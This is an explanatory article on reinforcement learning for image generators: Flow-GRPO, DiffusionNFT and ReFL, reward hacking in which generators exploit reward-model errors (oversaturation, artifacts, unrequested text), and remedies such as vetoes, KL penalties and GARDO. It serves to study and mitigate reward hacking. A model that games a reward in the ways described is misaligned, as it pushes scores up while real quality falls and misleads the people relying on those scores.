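Suppose the generator makes four pictures of the cups and the book, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps that led to the last two pictures more likely and the steps that led to the first two less likely. The first and last pictures each have three times as much influence as either of the middle two.

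Only differences within the group matter. Scores of 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 5.8 would give the same advantages, and so would 2, 4, 6 and 8. This removes the arbitrary shift between prompts that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves in the scores, but it also removes any information about whether the group is good overall. If all four pictures have three cups, the one that scores 0.8 still gets an advantage of 1.34, and training makes that picture more likely.

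Now suppose the reward model gives the pictures nearly equal scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. The standard deviation shrinks along with the differences, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A gap of 0.001 now has the same effect as a gap of 0.2 did before. This helps if the small gaps reflect real improvements, but if they come from a slightly brighter background, the generator learns to brighten backgrounds just as strongly as it would learn a real improvement. If all four scores are exactly equal, the generator learns nothing from the group.

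The full objective also limits how much one batch of images can change the generator:

$$J=\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

$G$ is the number of images in the group, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a step's likelihood now to its likelihood when the generator made the image. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, a step with a positive advantage would stop contributing to updates from that batch once it was 1.2 times as likely as it was then.

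Every step in generating an image gets the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. If the early steps place two cups correctly but the late steps blur the paint, a low score counts against both sets of steps.

### What Flow-GRPO and its successors achieved

The rise in GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% came mostly from the tasks where the generator had been weakest. Counting improved from 50% to 95% and position from 24% to 99%. The reward used the same kind of detector as the test, so some of the gain could come from adapting to the detector. But the generator also improved on tasks it wasn't trained on. After training on prompts with two to four objects, its accuracy on prompts with five or six rose from 13% to 48%. On a different test with more varied objects and relations, its score for positions in the picture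 rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while its texture score fell slightly.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with fine-tuning on the best image in each group, fine-tuning on images weighted by score, and DPO on the best and worst images. With the same group size for every method, Flow-GRPO performed best with both GenEval and PickScore as the reward. DPO with regularly updated pairs came second.

Later methods mostly try to work out which steps contributed to the score. In their 2026 survey, Liu, He and Li describe DenseGRPO, which predicts the finished picture at each step and rewards the step for how much the predicted picture's score improves. Compared with ordinary Flow-GRPO, it raised GenEval accuracy from 71% to 74% and PickScore from 22.5 to 23.1. The original Flow-GRPO paper reported 95% on GenEval, far above the 71% here, so the set-ups must differ, and the gain might not carry over.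 TreeGRPO splits one partly finished picture into several continuations and compares their scores. The continuations share their early steps, so any differences between them must come from the later ones. TreeGRPO made training 2.4 times as fast.

Other methods deal with groups whose scores are close together. SuperFlow makes more images for prompts whose scores vary widely and fewer for the rest. VGPO adds a term based on the absolute scores, so training depends on more than the differences within a group.

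### DiffusionNFT trains on finished images

Flow-GRPO has to store every step that led to an image and can only use samplers that add noise. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both constraints by training with the forward process, which adds noise to finished pictures, just as developers do when they first train such generators. It works with any sampler and needs only the finished pictures and their scores.

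The method first turns each score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1. It subtracts the group's average, divides by a scale $Z$, limits the result to the range from −1 to 1, and maps that to the range from 0 to 1. With $Z$ at 0.3, the four scores from the example become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. It then adds noise to each picture and uses this loss:

$$L=r\,\|v_\theta^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^--v\|^2$$

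$$v_\theta^+=(1-\beta)v_{\mathrm{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v_\theta^-=(1+\beta)v_{\mathrm{old}}-\beta v_\theta$$

The target $v$ is the correct velocity for the noisy picture, and $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction of the generator that made the picture. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the update and is not the KL weight. When $\beta$ is 1, $v_\theta^+$ is the new generator's prediction, and $v_\theta^-$ is that prediction reflected about $v_{\mathrm{old}}$. A picture with $r=1$ therefore works like an ordinary training example. For a picture with $r=0$, the loss pulls $v_\theta^-$ towards $v$, which pushes the new generator's prediction away from $v$. At $r=0.5$, the two effects cancel at the start of the update.

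If $Z$ is the spread of scores across all prompts, nearly equal scores have little effect. In the earlier example, scores from 0.500 to 0.503 would all give values of $r$ very close to 0.5, whereas GRPO would amplify the differences.

Zheng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. The model's GenEval accuracy rose from 24% to 98% in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took about 4,000 to reach 97% from the same start. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in running time. Without the push away from bad pictures, the rewards collapsed almost immediately. Replacing the old generator completely after each iteration also made training unstable, so they update it gradually.

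They then trained one generator on five rewards in stages. It reached 94% on GenEval. Its average score on ImageReward, which wasn't one of the five rewards, was 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the original generator with guidance. People did not rate the images, though. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since extended the method to generators that predict an average velocity.

### Passing the gradient straight through

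All the methods so far use only the reward model's score. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward in 2023, also uses the score's gradient, which is how the score would change if any part of the picture changed slightly. This can be calculated because the reward model is a neural network. ReFL passes the gradient back into the generator and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score.

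Passing the gradient through all 40 steps would take too much memory. Xu and colleagues predicted the finished picture from different steps along the way and scored each prediction with ImageReward. The scores were all low before step 15, but after about step 30 they generally separated good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the early steps without tracking gradients, picks a random step from the last ten, predicts the finished picture from there, and passes the gradient back through that one step. Always using the last step made training unstable and gave poor results.

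ReFL also keeps training the generator on ordinary captioned images to prevent rapid overfitting. Xu and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 466 prompts from real users. People preferred its images to those from the original generator 58.8% of the time. Training on a filtered dataset was the next best method at 55.2%, while weighting images by their scores reached 39.5%.

ReFL and Flow-GRPO are more closely related than they look. Zheng and colleagues show that Flow-GRPO estimates the reward's gradient by trial and error, using a mathematical result called Stein's identity:

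$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+n\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]=n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(x+n\epsilon)\big]$$

If noise that makes the cups redder tends to come with higher scores, the average of score times noise points towards redder cups. This estimate is less precise than a direct gradient, but it doesn't require passing gradients through the remaining steps, so Flow-GRPO can also train the early steps, which settle the layout. ReFL trains only late steps, so it's probably better at improving texture and colour than at changing three cups into two.

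### Cost, gradients and errors

| Use of the score | Main cost | Needs a differentiable reward? | When errors in the score are likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n images for each one delivered | No | At once, but only in the selected image |
| DPO | Making and ranking the pairs, then training | No | After training on each set of pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | New images and scores throughout training | No | Gradually, as the generator changes |
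| ReFL | Memory for gradients through both models | Yes | Probably soonest |

ReFL needs a reward with a gradient, so it can't use an object detector's count, which jumps from one whole number to the next. It also can't directly use a verdict that a VLM writes as text, but it can use a scoring head or the VLM's probability of answering "yes", as Wu and colleagues did with RewardDance.

The last column is partly inferred, since none of these experiments compared all four uses with the same reward model. A direct gradient can follow small features of the reward model that random trials would average out, so ReFL probably exploits the reward model's errors soonest. Training length and the strength of any penalty also matter, so a short ReFL run may do less damage than thousands of iterations of reinforcement learning.

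Errors can also stay hidden if developers only check scores similar to the reward. Zheng and colleagues tested a generator that Liu and colleagues had trained with PickScore as the reward. Its PickScore had risen from 22.34 to 23.50, as had its second Human Preference Score and ImageReward results. But its GenEval accuracy had fallen from 63% to 54%, so it had become worse at drawing the objects, colours and positions people asked for.

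## What happens when the generator exploits the score?

What happened to the generator trained on PickScore is an example of reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Reward hacking doesn't require intent, despite its name, because training makes high-scoring pictures more likely.

*GARDO* uses a stricter definition, in which a reward is hackable if maximising it can leave a generator worse, by the true standard, than it was before training. A generator that improves and then loses half its gains hasn't hacked the reward by this definition, even though stopping training earlier would have produced a better generator.

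### Why training finds the errors

A picture's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error. Training raises the total, and a larger error does this just as well as better quality. Suppose quality and error vary independently across pictures, follow bell curves and have the same spread. A picture that scores 2 points above average will then be only 1 point better on average, and the other point will be error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, where $q$ is quality, $e$ is error, $r=q+e$ is the score and bars mark averages:

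$$\mathbb{E}[q\,|\,r]-\bar q=(r-\bar r)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

In this simple case, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the generator changes. Suppose people judged pictures that ranged from dull to fairly colourful, and usually chose the more colourful one. The reward model learns that more colour is better. Its training data included no garish pictures, so it may extend the trend and score a garish picture highest of all. Gao and colleagues give a similar example with the length of written answers, and they think errors of this kind cause most of the fall in quality.

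The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that exploits are often easier to learn than real improvements. A generator can brighten every picture in much the same way, but drawing the right number of cups requires a different layout for each prompt.

### The rise and fall of quality

To measure how true quality changes during training, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by language models. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the smaller models' scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

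The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose quickly at first, levelled off and then fell. With best-of-n, the benefit grows in proportion to the distance from the original generator, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, while the damage grows with the square of that distance. The damage is therefore tiny at first but eventually outweighs the benefit. Gao and colleagues worked out this curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but at a larger KL divergence.

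Larger reward models and more labels led to higher gold scores and less damage. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger generator gained less from training because it started better, but it didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one did.

These experiments used text models, with a gold model standing in for people, so they leave out any gap between what annotators choose and what users want. Training without a separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for text models trained with methods such as DPO.

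### Each reward distorts pictures in its own way

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues trained copies of Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images, with different rewards. One copy learned from the second version of the Human Preference Score (HPS), one from an object detector, and one from a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth learned from HPS and the detector together.

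The copy trained on HPS made vivid, oversaturated pictures and got worse at drawing the right objects in the right places. Its results on the other measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The copies trained on the detector or the VLM drew simple scenes with the requested object in the middle, and their aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

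All four copies also produced structural faults, called artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and people had identified one image as having artifacts and the other as having none. A reward model got one point for scoring the image without artifacts higher and half a point for a tie.

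| Scored by | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did about as well as chance. UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in nearly half the pairs, and with GRPO, a tie does nothing to discourage the faulty image. When its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time.

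### Adding a check for faults

Hong and colleagues added their own reward model, ArtifactReward, which prompts an ordinary VLM to judge whether an image contains unrealistic faults and uses the probability of "no" as the score. They used about 200 example images to improve the question rather than retrain the VLM. A language model suggested new wordings based on the VLM's mistakes and kept those that worked best. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic styles. Because the researchers tuned the question on images of this kind, ArtifactReward had an advantage over the other reward models in the test.

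They then retrained Janus-Pro with ArtifactReward added to each reward, and GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 1. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS made the pictures more realistic but less attractive.

| | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
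| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic ratings to less exaggerated colour. When they combined ArtifactReward with the object detector instead, realism improved and aesthetics didn't get worse, so the trade-off between them seems to come from a reward that favours striking pictures.

The effect of a reward also depends on how good the generator is before training. Training with HPS made the weaker 1-billion-parameter model's pictures more realistic, despite their faults. The 7-billion-parameter model started out better, and training with the same reward made its pictures less realistic and slightly less faithful to their prompts.

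ArtifactReward still scored the faulty image higher in about a fifth of the pairs. It also scores images without using the prompt, so a flawless picture of three cups would score as well as a flawless picture of two, whichever number the prompt asked for.

### Training on five million votes

Ban and colleagues tested whether a much larger reward model, trained on far more data, would avoid these problems. They started from a VLM with 27 billion parameters and trained it on 5 million Arena votes comparing images from more than 100 generators. During training, they slightly varied the images' brightness, contrast and colour and added a little noise, so that the model would depend less on such details.

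The researchers used this reward model and DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena users. At five points during training, Gemini-3.5-flash compared the new generator's images with the original's on 1,000 other prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers reported the best of the five results.

When the generator was trained on the preference score alone, the reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell, even though the score had been learned from five million votes. The new generator's win rate against the original peaked at 0.507, where 0.5 would mean it was no better. Its images stayed at least as attractive as the original's, but they followed the prompt less well, and this gap widened as training went on. Ban and colleagues explain that a single score lets gains in attractiveness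 make up for missing objects.

### Questions about what should and shouldn't be there

The researchers then added rubric rewards. A language model wrote about 18 yes-or-no questions for each prompt, a VLM answered them for each image, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. One user had asked for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. The questions included whether there were skulls in the image and whether they were tiny. If there were no skulls, the question about their size automatically counted as a "no".

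These questions reward a generator for including things, so it may include too much. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toys easier to recognise but contradicted the prompt.

Ban and colleagues therefore added questions about what an image should leave out, such as objects or scenery the prompt didn't request. When they applied these to every prompt, the generator started removing harmless details and leaving backgrounds blank. Someone who types "cat in red moccasins" probably doesn't mind a garden behind the cat. So they had a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and used this reward only for the strict ones, about 31% of the total. This intent gate raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642.

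The gate sometimes gets the user's intent wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts. Of the 120 that the language model had classified as strict, they agreed that 100 were, and they found 22 more that it had missed. On those 22, the generator would not be penalised for adding things the user didn't want.

### How a veto works

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 failed images from their best generator so far and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt specified another style. They built a detector for each exploit, again by asking a VLM a question. For the photograph detector, they also show the VLM the original generator's image for the same prompt and ask which of the two looks more photographic.

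A detector could simply subtract points from the reward. The researchers instead used it to veto the preference score:

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the image's preference score, in standard deviations above the batch average. The number $v$ is 1 if a detector that applies to this prompt finds an exploit, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prompt asks for a watercolour of exactly two red cups and a blue book, and one of the generator's pictures looks like a photograph. Its preference score is 1.5. It gets 0.4 for including what the prompt asked for and −0.2 for leaving out what it shouldn't contain, for a total of 1.7. The detector finds the photographic style, so $v$ is 1, the preference score becomes $1.5-1\times1.5=0$, and the total drops to 0.2. A preference score of −0.8 would have stayed the same, because the veto only removes positive scores.

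Suppose a real watercolour of the same scene has a total of 0.5. Subtracting 1 point from the photograph would leave it with 0.7, so it would still beat the watercolour. With the veto, the watercolour wins. A veto also gives no credit for passing the detector. If passing earned points, the generator could raise its score by making pictures that pass but are worse in other ways.

| Rewards used to train FLUX.2-dev | Win rate, Gemini-3.5-flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
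|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| With questions about what to include | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| With gated questions about what to leave out | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| With an added penalty for exploits | 0.526 | 0.473 |
| With vetoes instead of the penalty | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Average of the generators with and without vetoes | 0.660 | 0.572 |

The veto clearly did better than the added penalty, with a win rate of 0.635 against 0.526, but no better than leaving out the detectors, which gave 0.642. It mainly changed why the generator won, with more wins due to clean text and fewer due to composition and style.

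Ban and colleagues combined the two generators by averaging their weight changes from training, which raised the win rate to 0.660. This may have helped because the two had failed on largely different prompts. Averaging two stages of the run with vetoes gave only 0.644. These differences are small, and the 95% intervals for 0.642 and 0.660 overlap.

### Did people prefer the new images?

Arena users also compared the generators without knowing which was which. Arena turns the results into an Elo rating, which goes up when a generator wins. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 to 1190.3 with the gated questions, and to 1202.1 after the averaging. The total gain of 69 points means people would prefer the new generator's image to the original's about 60% of the time. These votes are much stronger evidence than a rating from another model. But 57 of the 69 points came before the vetoes, and the last 12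 are within the margin of error of about 13 points.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Ideogram-4, already the best open generator on the leaderboard. Preference-only training did far more harm this time, with a win rate of 0.266. With the gated questions and an extra reward for correct text, the win rate was 0.553, and Ideogram-4's Elo rating rose by about 20 points. A reward model's mistakes may matter more when the generator is already good, as they did with the larger version of Janus-Pro.

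### How much do more votes help?

Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev with earlier versions of the reward model, saved after training on fewer votes. All these runs used the gated questions but no vetoes.

| Preference pairs seen | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 5.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.537 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.642 |

Most of the improvement came with the first 100,000 pairs, and the next 400,000 added almost nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments with text models, the benefit of training grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, up to a limit set by how far the generator could move from its starting point. By that rule, later comparisons add much less than earlier ones. But going from 100,000 to 500,000 pairs should still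 have brought more than half as much improvement as going from 10,000 to 100,000, and it brought only about a twentieth as much.

Some of this is probably chance. The win rate of 0.642 has a margin of error of about 0.025, and if the other win rates have similar margins, neither the flat step nor the rise after it is reliable. The overall trend is more believable, and it suggests developers with 100,000 votes may gain more from adding rubric questions than from collecting another 400,000.

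### How far to trust the Arena results

Ban and colleagues ran each experiment with one random seed, so they can't show how much the results would vary across training runs. They also chose the best of five stages using the same 1,000 prompts on which they reported the results, which slightly inflates the win rates. On 791 prompts from another test, the averaged generator's win rate was 0.601, compared with 0.527 for preference-only training, so the advantage of combining rewards isn't limited to the prompts used to select the generator.

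All six authors work for Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard. Users voted without knowing which generator made each image, so the authors had no obvious way to influence individual votes. But the training prompts, the votes used to build the reward model, and the final ratings all came from the same website. The Elo gain therefore shows that Arena's users liked the result, but people elsewhere may have different preferences.

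The reward model was built from the same VLM that answered all the rubric and detector questions, so every part of the reward may miss faults that this VLM can't detect. Nobody manually checked the questions about what to include.

### What a KL penalty allows

*PAST* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning for image generators, describes reward hacking as unresolved. The most common remedy is the KL penalty. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) works out how far the penalty lets the generator move when the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for any other. If $p_0(x)$ is the original probability of an image and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal trained generator satisfies:

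$$p^*(x)\le e^{1/\beta}\,p_0(x)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.04, an image can become up to $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as likely, compared with up to 16 times for best-of-16.

Suppose the original generator produces a particular glitch once in a million images, and a detector wrongly gives the glitch a reward of 1. If the generator switched to producing only these glitches, the KL divergence would be the logarithm of a million, or 13.8, and the penalty would be $0.04\times13.8=0.55$. If the generator would otherwise get no reward on that prompt, the switch would still give it a net gain of 0.45. The penalty therefore discourages large changes that bring little reward, but can't stop the generator from adopting a rare exploit that brings a lot.

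*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the penalty mainly slows hacking. Generators trained with and without it had similar faults once they reached similar rewards. Gao and colleagues found the same with text models, where the penalty worked like stopping training early. In the Flow-GRPO experiments described earlier, however, the penalty protected image quality at the same accuracy. The results may depend on the reward and the settings, so a penalty that worked in one case may not work in another.

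With a stronger penalty, the generator learns less of the task. In the *GARDO* experiments, a generator trained without a penalty reached 95% on GenEval after 2,000 steps, while one trained with a penalty reached 81%, though its pictures looked better by other measures. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) instead adjusts the penalty during training. With DiffusionNFT, this led to fewer blank white backgrounds while the scores stayed high.

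### Combining several reward models

An ensemble uses several reward models, in the hope that if one scores a flawed picture too highly, the others won't. This works only if the models make different mistakes. HPS and the object detector have different weaknesses, but neither reliably detects an extra limb, so training on both still produced extra limbs.

Adding the scores together creates another problem, because a large gain on one can hide a loss on another. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that the weakest reward model is usually the easiest to exploit. It reports that training a generator on CLIP's score alone raised that score by 7.3% after 400 steps, while two scores based on human preferences fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. In a weighted sum, the gain could easily outweigh the losses.

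The paper also points out that some prompts can earn much higher scores than others. If training pushes every picture towards the same target, pictures for prompts with low maximum scores can reach it only by exploiting the score. The researchers set a separate target for each prompt, made up of pictures that no other picture beats on every score. A VLM checks for signs of hacking, and when it finds them, it removes the reward model responsible and returns training to an earlier point. People preferred the resulting images in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of the images improved on all four tracked scores. The method can't catch an exploit that the VLM and all the reward models miss.

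### Penalising only suspicious pictures

*GARDO* uses other reward models to decide where a KL penalty is needed. It trains on a single reward, such as whether the text in an image is correct, then ranks each image within its batch on that reward, on an aesthetic score and on ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on correct text, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its text ranking is 70 percentage points above the average of the other two, so the high reward looks suspicious. The penalty applies only to the images with the largest gaps, about 10% of them.

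Two other changes support this. The current generator periodically replaces the reference model, so the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. Good images also have more influence on training if they look different from the others generated for the same prompt, which protects variety.

With this method, the generator reached 95% on GenEval, the same as without any penalty. Its average HPSv3 score was 9.27, compared with 6.73 without a penalty and 9.70 before training. Its images were also more varied than the original generator's. The researchers separately tried GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation, a step that can turn tiny score differences into large updates. This helped a little but didn't prevent hacking.

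GARDO's weak point is the pair of models it uses to spot suspicious images. In Hong and colleagues' test, the aesthetic score ranked the clean image higher only 42% of the time, and ImageReward did so 68% of the time. If both models give a high score to a picture of a person with three arms, GARDO will detect no disagreement and apply no penalty. Replacing the reference model is also risky. If the generator has already learned a mild exploit, that exploit becomes part of the new reference model, and the penalty no longer discourages it. As with Hong and colleagues' experiments, the evidence for GARDO comes from automatic scores, so it isn't clear how much better the pictures would look to people.

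Vetoes are more precise than any of these methods, but developers can only veto an exploit they already know about. Ban and colleagues found the exploits they vetoed by examining failures from a finished run. Once vetoes block garbled text and unwanted photographs, the generator may learn another way to raise the preference score, one for which nobody has built a detector. People then have to look at the new images, and their judgements can also help retrain the reward model while the generator is still learning.

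## How does one reward model help to train the next?

A new reward model needs new training data, and collecting all of it from people is slow and expensive, so developers let existing models do part of the work. They do this in five main ways, which differ in how much they leave for people to judge.

| What the existing model does | What people still contribute |
|---|---|
| Checks people's labels and removes doubtful ones | Every label, though models can discard it |
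| Labels new pairs itself (pseudo-labels) | Only the earlier judgements that the model learned from |
| Writes rationales for people's choices | Every choice, but not the reasons |
| Trains a generator whose outputs become new training data | New labels if someone judges those outputs, otherwise only earlier judgements |
| Helps people to judge | The final decision about each output |

Developers can combine these methods, and a recent successor to HPSv3 is a good example.

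### New labels for a newer generator

*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a successor to HPSv3 that is meant to judge images from a wider range of generators. HPSv3's training images predate Qwen-Image, a recent and more capable generator. When the researchers trained Qwen-Image with reinforcement learning, its images for each prompt grew more alike, and the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for images from the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

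HPDv3++ is a new dataset built from six Qwen-Image pictures for each of about 185,000 prompts. Many of the prompts involve people, sports or written text, which earlier datasets covered poorly. All six pictures come from the same generator, as they do during reinforcement learning, so a reward model can't predict which picture is preferred just by recognising the better generator.

Annotators chose the best and worst of the six pictures twice, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetic quality. Each choice gave one preference pair, unless the pictures seemed equally good on that quality. The instructions for judging how well a picture follows the prompt mention object counts and left-right position. In the example of the cups and the book, one label could therefore record that the picture with two cups followed the prompt better, and another that the picture with three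 looked nicer.

This produced about 145,000 labels for following the prompt and 164,000 for aesthetics. The researchers then removed unsuitable prompts and duplicate pairs, and had HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B, an ordinary VLM, check the remaining labels. They discarded a label only if both models disagreed with the annotator. These steps left 95,000 labels for following the prompt and 117,000 for aesthetics.

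### Does the filter remove mistakes?

A simplified case with one model as the judge shows how such a filter can help. Suppose people label 1,000 pairs and are right 80% of the time. The judge is right 75% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Both then label 600 pairs correctly and 50 incorrectly. If developers keep only the 650 labels on which people and the judge agree, 92% of the labels they keep are right.

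Now suppose that in another 1,000 pairs, the correct picture has two cups but the picture with three is prettier. People are still right 80% of the time, but the judge usually favours the prettier picture, so it is right only 20% of the time. Both are right on about 160 pairs and both are wrong on about 160. The filter therefore keeps about 320 of the 1,000 labels, and only half of those are right, compared with 80% before filtering.

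This damage is easy to miss in a large dataset. If one pair in ten is of the difficult kind, about 90% of the remaining labels are still right. The dataset looks cleaner, even though it now contains less reliable information about counting.

The filter for HPDv3++ is safer because it removes a label only when HPSv3 and the VLM both disagree with the annotator. Suppose the annotators are right about 80% of the difficult pairs, HPSv3 about 20% and the VLM about 75%, and their mistakes are independent. The filter then keeps 81% of the labels, and 79% of those are right, so it does almost no harm. If the VLM is also right about only 20% of the pairs, the filter keeps 48% of the labels, and just 60% of those are right.

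HPSv3 and the VLM may well share some mistakes, because HPSv3 was built on an earlier VLM from the same family. HPSv3 gives only one overall score, so it doesn't separately measure how well a picture follows the prompt. If it scores the prettier picture higher, an annotator's correct label about the number of cups is kept only if the VLM's label matches it.

The totals don't show how many labels the two models removed, because they also reflect prompt cleaning and the removal of duplicates. Asking several people to judge a sample of the discarded pairs again would show whether the filter mostly removes mistakes. The HPDv3++ test set can't be used to check this, because the same filter removed the pairs on which both models disagreed with the annotator.

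### Learning new preferences without losing old ones

The researchers started from a version of HPSv3 that they had moved to a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained it on the new labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on new data alone can make a model forget what it learned before, so they used orthogonal gradient descent to prevent this.

At each step, they calculate one gradient, $a$, from a batch of new pairs and another, $b$, from a batch of old HPDv3 pairs. If the two point in broadly the same direction, the new gradient changes the weights as usual. If they conflict, which means that their dot product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part and uses $a'$ instead:

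$$a'=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

Suppose the model had only two weights, with an old gradient of (1, 0) and a new gradient of (−1, 2). The dot product is −1 because the gradients point in opposite directions on the first weight. The formula changes the new gradient to (0, 2), so training changes only the second weight. If the step is small enough, the loss on that batch of old pairs stays almost the same.

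The method worked fairly well. Accuracy on HPDv3 fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%, while accuracy on the new labels rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for aesthetics and from 67.4% to 79.8% for following the prompt. But it protects old preferences whether or not they are worth keeping. If the HPDv3 labels favoured strong colours, the method would treat an update that weakened this preference as a conflict and remove part of the update.

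### Training on images that nobody labelled

In the second stage, the researchers reused the new aesthetic labels and added unlabelled images. Some of these came from three generators of very different quality, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image, which each made images for about 12,000 prompts. Others came from SDXL and FLUX.1-dev at six points during reinforcement learning. The first-stage reward model supplied the scores for that training, so it helped produce some of the images that its successor learned from. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* also retrains a reward model on a generator's own outputs, but with labels from an automatic verifier.

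HPSv3++ uses two extra inputs when it scores an image. A small network estimates from the images how capable their generator is, and developers enter a number from 0 to 1 for how far reinforcement learning has progressed. HPSv3++ stays fixed while it trains a generator, unlike the reward model that Christiano and colleagues kept updating with new comparisons.

The unlabelled images affect training in two main ways. One part of the loss ranks images of the same prompt from different generators, presumably placing those from the more capable generator higher. Another part rewards the model for spreading out its scores within a group of images:

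$$L_{\text{std}}=-\log\big(1+\mathrm{Std}(r_1,\ldots,r_K)\big)$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_K$ are the scores of the images in the group. A larger standard deviation gives a lower loss, and other terms keep the spread from growing without limit.

| Accuracy (%) | HPDv3 | New aesthetic labels | New labels for following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 on the newer VLM | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
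| After the first stage | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| After both stages | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

The original HPSv3 has an advantage on the new labels because it was one of the two models in the filter, and the filter removed some of the pairs HPSv3 would have got wrong. This may partly explain why it did better on these labels than the version built on the newer VLM.

### Better judgement or more confidence?

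The researchers wanted wider spreads because they had noticed that a reward model spreads its scores more on familiar kinds of image. Before the first stage, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.79 for groups of Qwen-Image pictures, which were new to the model, and 3.53 for groups of the more familiar Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures. Training on the new labels raised the standard deviation for Qwen-Image to 5.63 and left the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost unchanged. But even if familiarity widens the spread, forcing the scores apart won't necessarily make the model better at judging unfamiliar images.

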